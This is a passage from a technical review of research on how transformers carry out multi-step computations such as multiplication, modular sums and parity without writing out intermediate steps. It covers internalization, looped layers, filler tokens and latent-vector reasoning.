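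This is the causal test missing from Bai and colleagues' account of storage, although it comes from a different network. Because the column sums match, the test doesn't show whether the state holds only the carry or the whole running total ĉ₃. In either case, the network would be computing an intermediate quantity of the multiplication without written steps or labels for it.

Even with spaces, the network learned the outermost digits first and the two middle ones last. Most of its remaining mistakes were in those two digits, and they were almost always off by one. A small error in computing a carry would produce this pattern, but so could a small error in a circular representation of digits.

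### Is the long-range dependency a property of multiplication?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that Bai and colleagues, among others, have misdiagnosed the problem. In Wei's view, distant digits have to interact only because researchers write the numbers in a line and ask for the answer in a fixed number of layers. On a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells.

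Wei works in binary, where each digit is 0 or 1. The grid has a column for each digit of the second number and a row for each digit of the first, plus empty rows for the carries. Each cell starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. Two rules then apply at every step:

1. A number outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so aᵢbⱼ eventually arrives in row i + j of the first column.
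2. A number in the first column leaves its remainder after division by 2 where it is and passes half of itself, rounded down, to the row below.

Take 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary. Both columns start as 1, 1, 0, 0, and the first column then changes as follows:

| Step | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

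After the first step, the column contains the sums s₀ to s₃. The next two steps move a carry down one row at a time, and the result is 1001 in binary, or 9.

A network with 321 parameters learned these rules from numbers of two to six binary digits. It takes only a cell and its immediate neighbours as input and applies the same weights repeatedly. It solved every test problem, at lengths up to 4,096 binary digits. None of the transformers discussed above comes close to extending its method this far beyond its training data.

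The comparison with direct training is unfair, though, because Wei's network starts with all the partial products on the grid. It also trains on intermediate grids paired with the correct next grid, which the true rule generates. That is much more guidance than Bai and colleagues' added loss provides, and direct training has nothing like it. The result shows that the rules are simple and easy to learn from worked steps, but not that a network could discover them from final answers. Wei also tested only binary numbers and expects decimal carries to need a more elaborate encoding.

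In the grid, a middle digit still depends on the same products, and information has to travel across the grid to reach it, which took 4,106 steps for the longest numbers. Wei does not count information that moves one cell at a time as a long-range dependency. That definition is reasonable for a network that can repeat a step as often as necessary. A two-layer transformer can't do this, so it must bring distant digits together almost immediately, as Bai and colleagues describe.

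Wei trained transformers on the same grid. Even with this better layout, they learned to predict single steps perfectly but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat those steps on numbers longer than any in training. Bai and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the network could not learn the middle digits even for numbers of the same length as those in training.

Wei's argument that distance along the line is a poor measure of difficulty is better supported. The spaces in Satariyan and colleagues' experiment put the digits nearly twice as far apart, yet accuracy rose from 1% to as much as 89%. Qiu and colleagues' networks had trouble where rows overlapped, even when only two rows did. The number of products a network must combine for one digit therefore seems to matter more than the distance between digits.

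It is still unclear how much of Wei's result comes from the local design and how much from the step-by-step guidance. Training the same small network on only the starting grid and the final product would help separate the two. If the network still learned the rules, the design would explain most of the result. If it got stuck, that would suggest the guidance was a large part of why it learned, as it was for the internalized transformer.

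## Which computations can be internalized, and what is lost?

Tsilivis and colleagues studied chains of calculation much simpler than multiplication, so they could vary the rule, the length of the chain and the shape of the network separately. Their networks seem to replace the written procedure with one that has fewer sequential steps, which works on typical inputs but often fails on unusual ones.

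### Keeping a running total

In the main task, the network reads a list of numbers from 0 to n − 1 and has to give their total modulo n. If n is 7 and the numbers are 5, 4 and 6, the written steps are the running totals 5, 2 and 1, and the last one is the answer. In a second task, each input rearranges three objects, so the order of the inputs matters. The lists have 15, 20 or 25 inputs.

For the main comparison, Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 30 random seeds per setting. Accuracy in each run ended up either high or close to chance, so they counted how many runs passed 95% on new problems instead of averaging the scores. For running totals, each network trained on 6.4 million fresh sequences. With n = 7 there are more than 10²¹ possible lists of 25 numbers, so memorisation could not have produced these scores.

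Direct training failed even on these simple sums, but training with written steps succeeded. Internalization, which removed the steps from the beginning, often succeeded too, including on the rearrangement task.

The failure of direct training is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose networks learned similar tasks without writing anything but received a label after every input. The first few labels in a sequence require only one or two steps, so every training sequence included some easy problems. Internalization found working solutions with the same network design that direct training used, so the design did not cause the failure.

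Some networks with only one layer also succeeded. For n = 3, these networks were wide, with vectors of 2,048 numbers and an MLP width of 8,192. They were also trained on a different schedule, in which the examples showed first every total, then every second one, then every third. One layer cannot compute a long series of totals one after another, so these networks must have learned a parallel method.

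### Why width helped more than depth

If internalized steps stacked up vertically, with one layer for each, a 25-step problem should suit a 25-layer network. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this for n = 7 with three designs of about 20 million parameters each:

| Layers | Vector length | MLP width |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 344 | 512 |

Extra width raised the success rate more than extra depth did, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. The same pattern held at two other sizes, and for n = 11 and n = 13.

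A network that merges numbers only in pairs needs five layers to combine 25 of them, so the four-layer networks must combine more than two at once in at least one layer. Attention can add many numbers at once, and the MLP can then turn the sum into a remainder. For n = 7, the sum of 25 numbers can be anything from 0 to 150, and over that range the remainder climbs to 6 and drops back to 0 a total of 21 times. An MLP has to build this sawtooth out of many simple pieces, which could explain why a wider one helps. However, Tsilivis and colleagues did not use probes or patching to check what their networks compute.

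Extra layers could also still help, because every network was trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, and a deep network might need different settings. The 25-layer networks also had fewer attention heads per layer (86 instead of 128), and in a separate experiment with n = 2, more heads made internalization more likely. The comparison between four and ten layers is cleaner because both designs had 128 heads per layer and the same vector length.

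### Why a prime modulus is harder

The value of n affected internalization, though it made no apparent difference with written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues tried every n from 3 to 17 on 25-step problems and found lower success rates when n was prime. Networks did worse with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. Widening the MLP from 256 to 2,048 generally helped, but it helped less for primes.

As a possible explanation, they show that a network can split the work when n has several different prime factors. The method uses the Chinese remainder theorem. For n = 6, every number has its own pair of remainders after division by 2 and by 3:

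| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To add 5, 4 and 5 modulo 6, the network can keep one total modulo 2 and another modulo 3. The total modulo 2 is 1 + 0 + 1, which is 0. The total modulo 3 is 2 + 1 + 2, which is 2. Among the numbers 0 to 5, only 2 has these two remainders, so the answer is 2, which agrees with 14 modulo 6. The network can apply these two smaller rules at the same time instead of using one larger rule.

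The full construction merges the numbers in pairs, with an MLP width of

4 × (sum of the prime-power factors of n) + 2 × (number of those factors) + 4.

The width is 40 for 15, whose factors are 3 and 5, and 58 for 13, whose only factor is 13 itself. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that networks internalize some values of n more easily because their solutions are smaller and take fewer examples to learn.

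The conjecture does not fit the result for 16. Since 16 is a power of a single prime, the construction cannot split it, and the formula gives a width of 70. That is more than for 11 or 13, yet 16 was easier to internalize. The MLP width was also 256 even in the narrower networks, several times what the construction requires for any n tested.

Another possibility is that a composite modulus lets the network learn in stages. For n = 16, a network that can compute only whether the total is odd or even can rule out half the answers. Learning the remainder after division by 4, and then by 8, would halve the remaining options each time. A prime modulus has no such exact intermediate steps. One could test this by checking whether the wrong answers of partly trained networks for n = 16 mostly have the same parity as the correct answers.

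The difference between primes and composites may also be less sharp than the exact construction implies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained to add two numbers use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder method, which can also work when n has no suitable factors. If the same is true of longer sums, a network could use approximate parts when n is prime in place of the exact ones that a composite n offers.

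### What happens on unusual inputs

Internalized networks were much less reliable when the input numbers were skewed towards larger values. In training, every number from 0 to n − 1 was equally likely. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, Tsilivis and colleagues drew each number by a method equivalent to tossing a coin n − 1 times and counting the heads, with an 80% chance of heads on each toss. For n = 3, the probabilities change as follows:

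| Number | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% |
| 1 | 33% | 32% |
| 2 | 33% | 64% |

For n = 2, the test makes 1 appear 80% of the time instead of 50%. The length of the list, the available numbers and the rule stay the same.

The average sum of 25 numbers, before reduction modulo 3, rises from 25 in training to 40 in the test. A sum of 40 is 3.7 standard deviations above the training average, so sums that large were rare in training.

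Skewed inputs should hardly affect a network that works step by step, because each step still adds two numbers below n, and training covers all those pairs. Networks that wrote out their steps lost little or no accuracy, but internalized networks passed 95% far less often on skewed inputs than on ordinary ones. In two runs that the researchers tracked throughout training, with n = 3 and n = 4, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as they removed more of the written steps.

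Some networks therefore answered ordinary problems almost perfectly and skewed ones badly. More layers helped with this for n = 2 but not for n = 3 or n = 5.

Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the MLP is responsible. With written steps, it only has to reduce the sum of two numbers. As the steps disappear, it has to reduce the sum of more and more numbers, and evenly distributed inputs rarely produce extreme sums, so it gets little training on them. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that count 1s, but they also showed that accuracy depended on the count. Measuring accuracy for each total, or adding some skewed lists to the training data, would test the explanation for internalized networks, but Tsilivis and colleagues report neither experiment.

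They also distinguish two senses of internalization. In the strict sense, the faster network must give the same answer as the slower procedure on every input. In the looser sense, the two need only have similar average error on inputs of a particular kind. The networks that failed on skewed inputs had internalized their sums only in the looser sense, which a test on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish from the strict one.

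### Learning a hidden parity

To explain why removing steps gradually can succeed where direct training fails, Tsilivis and colleagues proved a theorem about a harder problem. The input is a list of d random bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s at k particular positions is odd or even. The network is not given these positions.

Finding the positions that matter is difficult because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a random one. Suppose the answer depends on nine positions and the network has found eight of them. The ninth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network's answer is right only half the time. With 20 bits there are 167,960 possible sets of nine positions, and accuracy doesn't show which wrong sets are close to the right one.

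*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a formal version of this for gradient-based training. When k is proportional to d, tiny errors in the gradients can keep a method that takes a reasonable number of steps close to guessing. As with the chained rearrangements earlier, the examples contain enough information, but averaged gradients obscure it. An algorithm can find the positions by treating the examples as simultaneous equations, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

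Training on partial answers removes the difficulty. Kim and Suzuki showed that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training includes the parities of smaller groups of the hidden bits. Their network still has to write out those parities when tested. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a similar network can learn to answer without writing them out.

Suppose the input is 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, which all contain a 1. The written steps give the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, then of all three: 1, 0, 1. Training removes them from the beginning:

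| Phase | Steps in the training text | First output required | Positions the network has learned to add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 5 and 7 |

In the first phase, the network also learns to write the whole sequence. After that, it has to find only one more position in each phase. By the last phase, it adds up all the hidden bits at once and gives the parity directly.

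The proof uses a fixed zigzag function, σ, which is 0 at even whole numbers, 1 at odd ones and straight in between. At the start of a phase, the network's weighted sum for a given input is some whole number m, and σ(m) is the parity it has already learned. The new target is σ(m − x), where x is the next hidden bit. If training lowers the sum by v, the loss is

½ (σ(m − v) − σ(m − x))² = ½ (v − x)²,

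as long as v is within 1 of x. The right-hand side is the loss for ordinary linear regression, with x as the quantity to predict. Each phase therefore turns a problem with almost no useful gradient into one that gradient descent solves easily. The number of examples needed per phase grows roughly as d³, and the number of updates in proportion to d.

The network in the theorem is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning scores into weights that add up to one. Its attention depends only on position. Training changes only the attention weights, which the proof rounds to whole numbers after each phase. In an experiment with 20 bits and nine hidden positions, the same design learned the task without rounding.

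The theorem also cannot explain the loss of OOD accuracy, because its fixed zigzag gives the right parity for every possible sum, making the network correct on every input. A real network has to learn the zigzag from examples, and Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason their experiments turned out differently.

### Removing a whole level of steps at a time

The theorem's schedule takes k phases. Huang and colleagues proved that log₂ k stages are enough for a network with log₂ k layers when each stage removes a whole level of paired steps.

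Huang and colleagues write the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. A layer first averages the two bits, which gives 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they match. A fixed function, −cos(πt) in the experiment, then maps 0 to −1 and ±1 to +1, which gives the product. The proof needs only one update per stage, with slightly more than n² examples for an n-bit input.

With several layers, the proof must address two further problems. First, an untrained layer averages over all the earlier bits, which gives a value near 0 almost everywhere. The fixed function turns this into −1, so later layers would receive nearly the same signal whatever the input. Huang and colleagues prevent this with fixed gates that let each layer write only to the positions for its own level. Second, later training could disturb the layers that have already learned their part. The fixed function limits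 this because it is flat at the correct values and produces almost no gradient there. Rounding the weights removes the small change that remains.

In this network, each layer computes one level of the written steps. The one-layer network in Tsilivis and colleagues' proof computes the same kind of parity with a single sum, so internalization can lead to different kinds of solutions. But both proofs fix much of the design in advance, so neither shows which solution an ordinary transformer would find.

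### Training on every stage at once

The stages may not have to come in order, which fits the proof by Wang, Nichani and colleagues for mixed chain lengths. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a random mixture of stages, and it could answer directly and still write out its steps.

This also offers a way round the out-of-distribution problem. The mixed network was more accurate on skewed inputs when the researchers prompted it to write out all its steps, but a network trained in stages could not recover its accuracy this way. A user would still need to recognise an unusual input or request the steps every time.

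The researchers found a similar benefit in an MLP, which has no attention. It received 25 bits and had to learn the parity of 12 of them, without being told which 12 and with 10% of the training labels wrong. No fast method is known for learning parity from noisy labels. Eleven extra inputs gave the partial parities as hints, and a staged schedule gradually replaced them with random noise. Direct training without useful hints failed, but both the staged schedule and a random mixture of its stages succeeded with the same total amount of training.

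Training removed the MLP's hints from last to first, an order that had failed for transformers. An MLP always produces the answer at the same output, which fits the researchers' view that the transformers failed because the answer's position moved.

### Why chained facts may still need layers

These results seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose networks looked up chained facts in successive layers and needed about one more layer for each hop. Much of the difference probably comes from how easily each kind of chain can be shortened.

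Any stretch of a running total reduces to a single small number, as with the signed sums earlier, and any series of rearrangements of three objects is equivalent to one of only six rearrangements. But combining arbitrary facts requires tracking a destination for every entity.

A network could instead store the merged results in its weights. In Yao and colleagues' larger data set, that would take 40,000 entries (20 × 20 pairs of relations with 100 starting points each), compared with 4,000 for the single facts being combined. Looking up one entity at a time takes more layers but far less storage.

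Wang, Nichani and colleagues' network shows that parallel lookups are possible. But specifying its k hidden rearrangements of N objects takes an amount of information proportional to kN log N, so the network must grow with both the length of the chain and the number of objects. A running total, by contrast, uses the same small rule at every step.

The training methods differed too. Yao and colleagues never showed their networks written steps, while Tsilivis and colleagues began by showing all of them. One could separate the two explanations by internalizing chains of stored facts in wide and deep networks with equal numbers of parameters. If depth helped more than width, the difference between the two studies' results would probably come from the facts themselves. If width helped more again, the layer-by-layer lookups might result more from how Yao and colleagues trained their networks.

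## Does extra computation without written steps help?

A network that no longer writes out its steps has only one pass through its layers before the first answer token. To add computation without restoring the written steps, researchers have tried running the same layers several times, putting meaningless tokens before the answer, and feeding the network's hidden vectors back in as input.

| Method | What the network gains | Can a top-layer result return to the bottom layer? |
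|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | More passes over every position | Yes |
| Filler tokens | More positions in a single pass | No |
| Latent vectors | One more position and one more pass for each vector | Yes |

A network can run a longer sequence of computations only if results from its top layer can be fed back into the bottom layer. Extra positions let it do more computation in parallel.

### Running the same layers again

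A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends the output of its last layer back into its first. If f is a block of k layers and h stands for the vectors at all positions, the network calculates

h ← f(h)

T times before it answers. This takes about as much computation as kT separate layers, but the network stores the weights of only k.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared the two designs on three tasks without written steps. The first was adding 32 three-digit numbers. The second was tracing 32 hops back through a string of letters, where each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. The third was solving symbolic grade-school math problems modulo 7, with the equations out of order.

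| Network | Adding 32 numbers | 32 hops | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, used once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped 12, 6 or 8 times | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| 12, 6 or 8 separate layers | 100% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

The looped layer did about as well as networks with 6 to 12 times as many distinct layers, so these tasks seem to require depth much more than weights. Something besides depth also limited accuracy on the grade-school problems, since a network with four separate layers already scored 71.3% and doubling the depth added only about two points.

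A looped network also doesn't have to work step by step. Six passes through a single layer are too few to follow 32 hops one at a time, but they are enough if the network repeatedly merges hops in pairs, since five doublings reach 32.

### Using a stored fact at any hop

Sharing weights is particularly useful when the facts are stored in the weights. Ordinary transformers fail to combine two isolated facts because the second lookup happens in upper layers, which never stored those facts. In a looped network, the same layers do both lookups. After the first loop finds Michelle, the second can retrieve her birth year from the weights that stored it as a single fact.

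Kohli and colleagues tested this on a graph with the same number of facts as the one Wang and colleagues used, and the same share of isolated facts. A model with four layers used once and a model with eight separate layers both failed completely on questions that combine two isolated facts. A model that used four layers twice, which takes the same computation as eight layers, learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data. A model that used the four layers four times needed only about 2,000 passes and less wall-clock time.

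Activation patching supported the explanation. In the looped network, restoring the state at the first relation from anywhere in the first loop helped recover the answer, as expected if that loop finds the bridge entity. In the eight-layer network, the bridge entity for an isolated fact became readable only at about layer 7, too late for a second lookup. But Wang and colleagues could read it at layer 5 of their own eight-layer network, which also failed, so the bridge entity's late appearance cannot fully explain the failure.

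Sharing weights does not make every fact usable at once, as He and colleagues found with newly learned ones.

A looped network can also run more loops at test time than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on chains of up to 12 hops. With extra loops, a network trained with six loops reached 14 hops, and one trained with eight reached 19. Without them, the networks had trouble with any chain longer than those in training. Ordinary networks of up to 24 layers, which cannot add loops, did not extend to longer chains at all.

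Too many loops make the answer worse, a problem known as overthinking. The correct answer's lead over the next-best answer grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline. The researchers also wrote a rule that ends the run once the output has stopped changing and is confident. The rule requires confidence because the output can stop changing for a while before the network has finished a long chain.

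The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues started each block's output at zero, so a loop initially left its input unchanged. With ordinary starting weights, five runs that were identical except for their random seed behaved very differently, and one gained nothing from extra loops.

The benefit also varies between tasks. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped network to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, and found that it could handle larger problems than those it had trained on. Fixed-depth networks barely managed this. On nested true-or-false expressions and on relations described in text, looping did not raise accuracy, but the looped network came within two points of fixed-depth networks with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters.

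### Does each loop take one step?

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, looked for the individual steps in a task where every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network has to say which node lies up to 15 hops from a given start. Training labels never include the nodes in between. The researchers compared four layers looped eight times with 32 separate layers, which have eight times as many parameters, and counted the runs that solved every number of hops:

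| Learning rate | Four layers, eight loops | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The looped network performs far better than the network with separate layers at the highest rate, but most of the difference disappears at the middle rate. Separate layers can represent a solution, but training finds it only in a narrow range of settings. On a cycle of 32 nodes, one of three looped networks solved up to six hops, while the other two solved one or none. The networks with separate layers never got beyond one hop.

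Linear probes then showed when each node of an eight-hop problem became readable in the looped networks. With two layers and 16 loops, about one node became readable per loop in two of the three runs examined. With eight layers and four loops, several nodes became readable within a single loop. The second result is still compatible with stepwise computation, because each hop has four layers available on average.

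The 32 separate layers behaved differently. In a successful run on a four-hop problem, no node after the starting node was readable in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

To test whether the looped network uses these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state with the state from another problem that had the same cycle but a different start. In two runs, replacing the state after the second loop was enough to make the network give the other problem's answer every time. In a third run, they had to wait until after the sixth loop. This shows that the answer depends on the state, but not that the state holds only the current node.

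A stricter test copies the state from a problem with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the network would continue from that node along the cycle in its own problem. This happened in one of five runs. In another run, with 16 loops, the network answered correctly although most of the intermediate nodes were never readable. Some runs therefore give good evidence that the network works one step at a time, but looped networks can evidently learn other solutions too.

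### Dots before the answer

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. But the dots are the same whatever the network has computed so far, so they allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. A fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of dots remains within TC⁰.

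Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task suited to extra computation without written steps. In 3SUM, the network must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit is added separately modulo 10. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10, which is 0 modulo 10, and so do the second digits. A network could solve the task by adding a different pair at each dot, then checking all the sums at once for a third item that brings the total to zero. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, and each pair can be added without knowing the other sums.

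On lists of 12 three-digit items, a four-layer network with dots scored 100%. Without dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through its training data. On lists of six items, both versions learned the task.

The dots helped only after suitable training. Half of the successful network's training examples had, in place of dots, written steps that listed the sums of the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed around 71%, no better than without dots. When they used written steps in which later calculations depended on earlier results, eight of nine runs gained nothing from dots. The ninth scored over 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

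A second task, 2SUM-Transform, helps separate the effect of the filler dots from the effect of training on written steps. The network counts pairs that cancel, but the items in the prompt are scrambled, and the prompt shows how only at the end. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither. The network without filler did worse when written steps were added to its training, so the extra positions themselves must have helped.

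Pfau and colleagues also froze a trained 3SUM network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The network therefore does useful computation at the dots, most likely adding pairs of numbers, though the test does not identify what it computes at each one. The task and the training both suggest that the network works in parallel.

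### Filler in models that never trained with it

Older commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but some recent models do gain, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models. The models had to compute a value such as 3da − 79 from a short system of equations such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21", hidden among irrelevant equations. Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its accuracy by only three points.

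Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because positions before the question cannot attend to it.

The researchers used the logit lens to trace the intermediate results of an equation problem from the given value to the answer. Without filler, the results appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Computation with filler therefore looks like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, as the theory would suggest, although this comparison rests on averages from one task.

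They also took two problems with different intermediate values and swapped the information that later positions could read from the dots. The swap changed the answer in 35% of cases, but it produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. So the model uses the information at the dots, but it probably has other ways to reach the answer.

It is less clear why filler helps so much on a chain this short, when the model has about 60 layers. With filler, the answer position attended much less to the question and more to the dots, which attended to the question. Perhaps the extra positions give the model more chances to pick out the relevant equations.

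### Feeding vectors back in

When a transformer writes a token, it reduces the top layer's vector at the last position to a single choice from the vocabulary. Latent-vector reasoning skips that choice and uses the vector as the next input. After a fixed number of these rounds, the network switches back to text and answers. Each round adds a full pass through the layers that can build on the previous pass, which filler tokens cannot do.

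*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a well-known version called Coconut. Its training resembles stepwise internalization, except that each removed step leaves a vector in its place. For the report's first example, with ◦ for a vector, the training text would change like this:

| Stage | What follows the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | a = 8, b = 5, 9 |
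| 1 | ◦ b = 5, 9 |
| 2 | ◦ ◦ 9 |

The loss covers only the remaining text. Training therefore favors vectors that help predict what comes next, but does not require the first vector to encode the value 8.

Shen and colleagues' CODI, the method with six vectors, trains the network in a single stage. The same network learns both to write its steps and to answer after its vectors. When it answers after the vectors, an extra loss pulls its hidden state just before the answer towards the one it has after writing the steps.

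### A chain that forgets its beginning

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI network from scratch on chains in which each step multiplies the current value by the next input and adds 1, modulo 50. The inputs 3, 4 and 5 give 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50.

On two-step chains like this one, the network formed the intermediate value, and the researchers could read it with the logit lens at all six vectors. When they replaced the state at the marker just before the vectors with one from another problem, the network gave that problem's answer in 90% of cases. The same happened in 80% of cases when they replaced the first vector, and in under 1% when they replaced the fifth. The last input reached the answer position directly, by a separate route.

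This is stepwise computation, but most of it may not require feeding vectors back into the network. The intermediate value is already present at the marker, before any vector has been fed back, and the vectors mainly seem to carry it to the answer. On three-step chains, the second intermediate value became readable only near the end of the sequence of vectors, which is better evidence that the extra passes perform some of the computation.

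From four steps up to 31, the researchers could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values. Changing the number of vectors from 1 to 20 did not lengthen this visible part of the chain. The modulus made a much greater difference, as their accuracy figures for chains of mixed length show:

| Modulus | Written steps | CODI vectors | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
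| 43 (prime) | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 46 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |
| 42 | 100% | 66% | 36% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |

Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much information about earlier steps each multiplication discards. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the earlier information no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 nonzero inputs, 29 merge some different values into the same result. With a prime modulus, no nonzero input does this, and the answer depends on the whole chain. The low score for modulus 46 fits this account, since nearly all of its merging inputs only halve the number of possible values.

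They confirmed the explanation with chains of arbitrary functions on a small set of states. The network again kept a readable trace of the last intermediate value when some functions merged states, but the trace disappeared on long chains when none did. Merging cannot explain why Tsilivis and colleagues' networks also had trouble with primes, because adding a number never merges two values.

Much of CODI's success on long chains therefore seems to come from a heuristic shortcut that gives the right answer when the early inputs no longer affect it. The failure to read the earlier values would be weak evidence for this on its own, but the collapse at prime moduli makes the evidence much stronger. The vectors still beat direct training at every modulus. Oddly, a directly trained three-layer network left a more complete trace on five-step chains, with each intermediate value readable at the next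 input, while a five-layer version left almost no trace.

### Can a model answer without its vectors?

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed the vectors at test time to see how much the answers depended on them. They compared Coconut and CODI, which give the vectors little direct supervision during training, with two methods that supervise them more closely. SIM-CoT trains each vector so that a decoder can recover the corresponding written step. CoLaR trains its vectors to match averages over the tokens of the written steps.

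ProsQA is a set of logic problems, each with two possible answers. Removing every vector left accuracy almost unchanged for three of the methods, but CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The other three had evidently learned to answer these problems directly, so a high ProsQA score is weak evidence that a method reasons in the vectors.

On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy generally rose with the number of vectors. Without any vectors, CoLaR scored almost zero, while CODI with a LLaMA model of about a billion parameters still scored around 30%. Cui and colleagues treat CODI's 30% as a sign of a shortcut. It is also about what Shen and colleagues got from direct training on a similar model, and far below CODI's score with its vectors. Most likely, CODI can answer the easier problems directly and needs its vectors for much of the rest.

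The researchers also added overwhelming noise where the network switches from its vectors to the answer. Coconut's GSM8K score with LLaMA fell from about 34% to 20%, whereas the same noise in written steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. This test is less conclusive because a network could still answer correctly despite noise at the end while depending on its earlier vectors. Liang and Pan found that their network read its intermediate value from those earlier vectors.

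Coconut's designers hoped that one vector could hold several possible next steps, so that the network would explore them in parallel. Cui and colleagues found that vectors can hold several candidate steps, but the networks often dropped some before exploring them properly. The methods with closer supervision relied less on shortcuts but kept fewer candidates.

Close supervision can nevertheless bring accuracy near that of written steps. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, combined looping with a row of blank positions and trained each position to predict one token of the written steps. With a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on GSM8K came within a point of that achieved with written steps. Most of the steps could be read from the blank positions afterwards, as expected, since the model was trained to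 predict them there.

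## Do large language models show the same pattern when they answer directly?

Large language models learn from text that lists equations and facts in many different orders. If shuffled premises lead a small network to chain numbers, a large model may have learned to do the same. Lin and colleagues tested four pretrained models from 2024 and found a similar weakness with subtracted variables. Newer models can answer much harder questions directly, but researchers have mostly measured their accuracy and know little about how they reach their answers.

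### Subtracting a variable

Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B and told them to output only the final result. They kept every intermediate value between 0 and 22 so that the modulus made no difference. For each number of subtracted variables, they used 100 problems, each in three orders: forward, reverse, and a shuffle that began with the third equation and ended with the second.

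GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the equations. All four models did badly with two subtracted variables, and equation order mattered less than subtraction. The number of steps cannot explain the fall, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with equations in forward order and no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two subtracted variables.

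Rewriting the equations as sentences about numbers of apples gave much the same result:

| Model | Order | No variables subtracted | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 93% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reverse | 91% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 85% | 64% | 20% |

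Claude's scores are close to those of the small network trained on shuffled premises, but premise order still affected them. With two subtracted variables, Claude scored 35% with the premises in forward order and 5% in reverse.

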